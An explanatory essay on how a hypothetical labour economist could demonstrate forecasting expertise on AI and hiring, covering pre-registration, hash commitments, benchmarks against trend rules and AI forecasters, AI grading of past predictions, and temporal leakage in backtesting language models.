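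Reporters naturally write about the person who resigns, but many of that person's colleagues will have seen the same evidence and stayed. Their staying is weak evidence of what they believe, since they are paid to stay and may hope to make the technology safer from inside. Outsiders would learn more about what insiders think from an anonymous survey of everyone who had worked on the same systems than from any single resignation.

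## How could someone set out to demonstrate expertise to sceptics?

Suppose a labour economist called Maya says she can foresee how AI will affect hiring. She should settle the rules for testing this claim before she makes any forecasts, because once the results arrive, she and her critics will know which rules favour them.

### Agreeing on the claim and the questions

Maya first has to choose how much to claim. "I understand AI and jobs" is too vague to test, and "I know what AI will do to employment by 2045" can't be checked for nearly twenty years. She instead claims that, over the next two years, she will forecast hiring in occupations exposed to AI more accurately than a simple trend rule. Success wouldn't show that she can foresee mass unemployment in the 2040s, so a sceptic who cares only about that should say so before she starts.

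Next she needs a sceptic who will commit in advance to letting the result change his view, because otherwise he can dismiss it. On Astral Codex Ten, a blogger asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. His movement is spending much of its money on trying to secure such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably one these systems don't handle well. He may be right, and he admitted that this looked bad, but an expert who got the same response after two years of forecasting would have wasted her time.

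Maya and her sceptic then write down probabilities for a long list of questions and keep the ones they disagree on most, much as researchers do with conditional trees. Maya expects firms to cut trainee jobs first and to start hiring programmers again. The sceptic thinks interest rates explain most of what has happened to both kinds of job. If they both expect firms to hire fewer call-centre staff, they would learn little from a question about that.

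They also vary the questions, because one recession could make Maya look brilliant if she forecast less hiring in every occupation. The questions cover several industries, two countries and four half-yearly rounds, and include jobs for which she expects more hiring than the trend suggests. Since it can take hundreds of questions to tell skill from luck, they choose 120 about jobs exposed to AI. They add 40 about jobs that AI hardly affects, such as nursing and roofing. If she does just as well on those, she may simply be good at forecasting the labour market.

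Poor wording can ruin a test like this. World Monitor, a website that publishes its own forecasts, reported that it had to void 92 of its first 124 resolved entries because the criteria were too vague to judge, leaving only 32 to score. Careful drafting prevents most of these failures. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of annulled questions on Metaculus at about 8%. One of the paper's own questions failed because a US government shutdown stopped officials from collecting the data. Maya relies on official statistics, so she names a backup source for each question and states whether the first estimate or a later revision counts. A judge whom both sides accept will settle disputes without seeing anyone's forecasts.

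### Depositing the forecasts

Maya could post her forecasts on a public platform, which would date them and give her a crowd to compare herself with. But other people could copy her, and she could copy them. If she wants to keep her forecasts secret until a deadline, she can use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's string. She would do the following:

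1. Put all her forecasts in a file and add a long random password.
2. Calculate the hash and send it to the sceptic and the judge, who record the date.
3. Publish the file after the deadline, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and see that it matches.

The password stops people from guessing the contents. Without it, if the file held only one forecast in whole percentages, a rival could hash all 101 possible files and see which one matched.

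In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this method to test AI forecasters. They store the hashes on a blockchain, a public record copied across many computers, so the organisers can't quietly change an entry. They say that nobody can falsify or selectively report the resulting track records. The claim about falsification is plausible, but selective reporting is still possible. Anyone can join with a new address, so one person could enter fifty forecasters and later advertise only the best.

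Ordinary hashes have the same weakness. With ten yes-or-no questions, Maya could deposit 1,024 files covering every combination of answers, then open only the one that proved correct. The sceptic should allow Maya one deposit per round, under her own name, and count an unopened file as a failure.

### Choosing rivals

Maya claims to forecast better than a trend rule, so she and the sceptic must define that rule. Suppose bookkeeper hiring has been falling by 6% a year, and past trend forecasts have typically missed by 8 percentage points. If the misses follow a bell curve, the rule gives about a 31% chance that hiring will fall by at least 10%.

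A crowd median is usually a harder benchmark to beat, but someone has to control who is in the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could open puppet accounts and use them to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, which would improve her relative score. Where a prediction market covers the same question, its price is another good benchmark. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract each forecaster's Brier score from the market's, so anyone who copies the price scores zero.

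Maya should also compare herself with an AI forecaster. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, and at that price all 160 questions would cost about $1,300. An official who can buy forecasts so cheaply has little reason to consult an economist who is no more accurate, unless she offers something else. Maya may have her best chance of outperforming the AI on questions where an old pattern has stopped holding. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes AI forecasters that stuck to past patterns even when the present clearly differed. Somebody who knows why firms used to hire trainees should notice sooner when that reason no longer applies.

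All the rivals need to answer the same questions at the same time, which the AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench did not.

### The economist's results

Here are five of Maya's 160 questions, with invented forecasts and outcomes for 2027:

| Question | Trend rule | AI forecaster | Maya | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will firms hire at least 10% fewer customer-service staff? | 45% | 60% | 80% | Yes |
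| Will firms hire at least 10% fewer junior programmers? | 75% | 65% | 40% | No |
| Will law firms take on more trainees? | 40% | 45% | 65% | Yes |
| Will firms hire at least 10% fewer translators? | 60% | 65% | 85% | No |
| Will hospitals hire at least 10% fewer nurses? | 10% | 10% | 10% | No |

Her forecast about translators scored 0.72, twice as bad as the trend rule's 0.36. She publishes it with everything else, including any questions that the judge voided. These are the average Brier scores after two years:

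| Type of job | Questions | Trend rule | AI forecaster | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and support | 40 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Trainee and graduate | 40 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Technical and creative | 40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| All jobs exposed to AI | 120 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Jobs AI hardly touches | 40 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Maya and the sceptic had agreed that she would pass if she beat the trend rule by at least 0.04 on the 120 questions, and she beat it by 0.05. Her forecasts typically differed from the rule's by 25 percentage points, and the two had judged that the 120 questions, because they were related, were worth about 80 independent ones. On those figures, someone no better than the rule would pass by luck about 8% of the time, while someone with a real advantage of 0.05 would pass about 64% of the time.

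Maya is therefore eight times as likely to pass if she has the skill as she is if she lacks it. A sceptic who had given her claim a 10% chance should now give it about 47%, which is a large change but leaves a reasonable person undecided. If she also passed an equally good second test, the chance would rise to about 88%.

The sceptic can't conclude that she beats the AI forecaster, because luck would typically produce a bigger gap between them than her lead of 0.01. She led by 0.03 on trainee jobs, but that was the best of three groups and she hadn't singled it out beforehand. She could make a lead on trainee jobs her main claim in the next test.

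On jobs that AI hardly affects, she only matched the trend rule. This suggests her advantage elsewhere comes from knowing something about AI or the jobs it affects, though 40 questions are too few to be sure.

### Grading old predictions in bulk

Most commentators will never set up a test like Maya's, but AI systems can grade what those commentators have already said. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions from news stories and company reports, then look up the answers months later. An experienced forecaster checked 100 of the answers. Two were the opposite of the correct answer, and two more were answers to questions that the system should have voided. The check took 13 minutes per question, so a person would have needed about 325 hours to check all 1,499.

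An error rate of around 4% or 5% is good for such cheap work, but the errors affect some forecasters' scores more than others'. If a grader reverses 2% of outcomes, a forecaster who is always certain and always right will score 0.02 instead of 0, while someone who always says 50% will still score 0.25. The system also voided only five of the full 1,499 questions for having no fair answer, whereas the human checker would have voided three in the sample of 100. Its main model tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

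Ordinary speech is harder to grade, because someone must first decide what the speaker predicted. The outside reader who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also had an early-2025 AI model grade it without web access. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's marks differed from the reader's by 0.75 on average, and it graded a prediction about 2030 as though that year had already passed. Newer models with web access should do much better. Checking one model's grades against another's helps only if the two make different mistakes.

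Sports websites show how commentators could be graded on a large scale. MissedTakes' *How Accurate Are NFL Experts' Predictions?* covers 11,180 predictions by 851 American football pundits. It compares each prediction with a simple baseline, such as "the favourite wins" or "last season repeats". Of the 49 pundits with at least ten graded articles, 40 beat the baseline over their whole record.

AI commentary provides far fewer clear results. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, of which one had come true. The site selects the "loudest" claims, so its success rate is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are in general. A fairer grader would first choose whom to grade, then include every checkable prediction those people had made.

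### Replaying the past

Experts can also use AI to test their ideas without waiting. Maya could write down her theory of hiring and give it to an AI model whose training data ends in 2024. If the model predicted the hiring figures for 2025 better with her theory than without it, she would have some evidence for her theory within days.

It is hard to make sure that the model doesn't already know the answers. As Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu explain, when a model "forecasts" economic data from before its training ended, nobody can tell whether it is forecasting or remembering. Telling the model to forget doesn't solve this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only information available before January 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events they had probably read about and their scores on events they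 couldn't have read about.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from late 2024. A DeepSeek model with training data up to about the end of that year scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with data only up to September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions from after both models' training, so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from outcomes it had memorised in training.

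Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's Brier score. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance if it remembered nothing about the outcome, and the event happened. Its score would be 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which removes three-quarters of the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the error.

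The answers can also get in through the materials:

- **Search results.** *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 41% of them, at least one page that was supposedly old enough gave away the answer, often because someone had updated it. Forecasts made with pages that leaked strongly scored 0.10, compared with 0.24 for forecasts made with clean ones.
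- **The choice of questions.** Suppose a tester in 2026 uses only resolved questions and includes "Will AI win Olympiad gold by 2030?" The answer must be yes, since a "no" would still be years away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions that the tester could have resolved by now whichever way they turned out.

Researchers can't reliably find leaks by reading a model's explanation. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting the explanation into separate claims and checking whether each one relies only on information available at the time. This will catch obvious leaks, but Li and colleagues found that models' forecasts could benefit from later knowledge even when their explanations showed no trace of it.

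Another common check for whether a model has already seen the answers is whether it does worse on events after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using only questions whose answers the models couldn't have seen, and it still flagged four of them. Models know more about the months just before their training ended, so they forecast events close to that date better even without having seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly when training ended, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before the test period.

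Replaying events that happened after a model was trained is safer. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) took AI agents through January to March 2026 one day at a time, with a frozen archive of about seven million news articles and no web access. The agents answered 330 questions without a list of possible answers. The best agent's top answer was right 25% of the time, and it had given at least a 50% chance to 27% of its wrong answers. Several agents scored worse than if they had made no forecasts. This replay will stop being a fair test as companies train new models on news from early 2026.

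Researchers have also trained models entirely on old books and newspapers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one trained only on text written between 1700 and 1913. Maya could ask such a model how electric motors would change factory work, and test whether giving it her theory improves the answer. The model's makers checked whether later text had leaked into the training data by asking about events up to 2025. But failure to recall later events is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier ones. Small models trained on old text may also lack the knowledge needed to apply her theory well.

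Even after a good replay, the sceptic should ask for a live test. In 2024 researchers announced a "superhuman" AI forecaster, but a critic reported in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion of the claim, that its results didn't hold up on a fresh set of questions.

### What forecasts can't show

Maya may be right that firms will hire fewer trainees but wrong about the reason. Suppose firms that buy AI tools cut hiring more than other firms. AI may be the cause, or firms in financial trouble may be more likely to do both. A forecaster can predict the pattern without knowing which is true. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with AI forecasters and Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Economists can't do this with the economy, but a company could introduce AI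 in randomly chosen offices first, and Maya could forecast the difference in hiring between those offices and the rest.

Maya could also predict what unseen records will show. *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends that historians do this by saying what they would expect to find if missing evidence became public. If she thinks AI caused the fall in trainee hiring, she might predict that unpublished payroll records from 2025 will show the fall beginning within months of each firm's first AI contract. If they show hiring falling a year earlier, that would be evidence against her explanation, even if all her forecasts of total hiring were right.

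Some experts are most useful for finding mistakes in other people's work. A good labour economist might notice that a report has counted agency workers twice, but her Brier score wouldn't measure this ability. A sceptic could test it by giving her twenty reports, ten of them with planted errors, and counting the errors she finds and her false alarms.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If Maya's warning about trainee jobs leads the government to save them with a subsidy, her score will get worse. Sempere and Lawsen make a similar point about Ebola: the forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate one. Maya could give one probability with the subsidy and another without it, but only one of these will get a score. She could instead keep her forecast sealed until the government has decided, but that would withhold a warning that people need.

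### Why experts decline, and what might persuade them

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* complains that pundits who get things wrong may apologise, but go back to telling everyone what to believe the next week. Few of them publish checkable predictions, and the most successful have good reason not to.

Suppose a good score on a forecasting test would bring a famous professor two more speaking invitations a year, while a bad score would lose her ten. She should agree to the test only if she thinks she has at least an 83% chance of doing well. A newcomer who could gain ten invitations or lose one should agree if he thinks his chance is above about 9%. The professor's refusal is therefore only weak evidence that she lacks skill, and many of the people who volunteer for such tests will have little to lose.

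Experts have other reasons to refuse. At 15 minutes a question, Maya's forecasts would take 40 hours, even if she never revised them. An employee of an AI company may know the answers to some questions but have signed an agreement not to reveal them. Many experts also expect the public to misread probabilities, for example, by calling a 30% forecast wrong whenever the event happens.

Organisers could deal with some of this by paying experts for their time, announcing in advance that the first round is practice, and always showing each expert's scores beside those of rivals on the same questions. Governments, funders and editors have more influence because they decide whom to invite. If a ministry gave some preference to advisers with a published record, even an average one, the professor would have something to lose by refusing.

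Organisers could also let experts see their scores privately and choose whether to publish them, as long as the list of participants is public. Suppose ten economists take the test and the best three publish their scores. People will then think less of the other seven, which gives the fourth-best a reason to publish too, and then the fifth. If the list is secret, nobody can distinguish the economists who did badly from those who never took the test, so low scorers can keep quiet without hurting their reputations.
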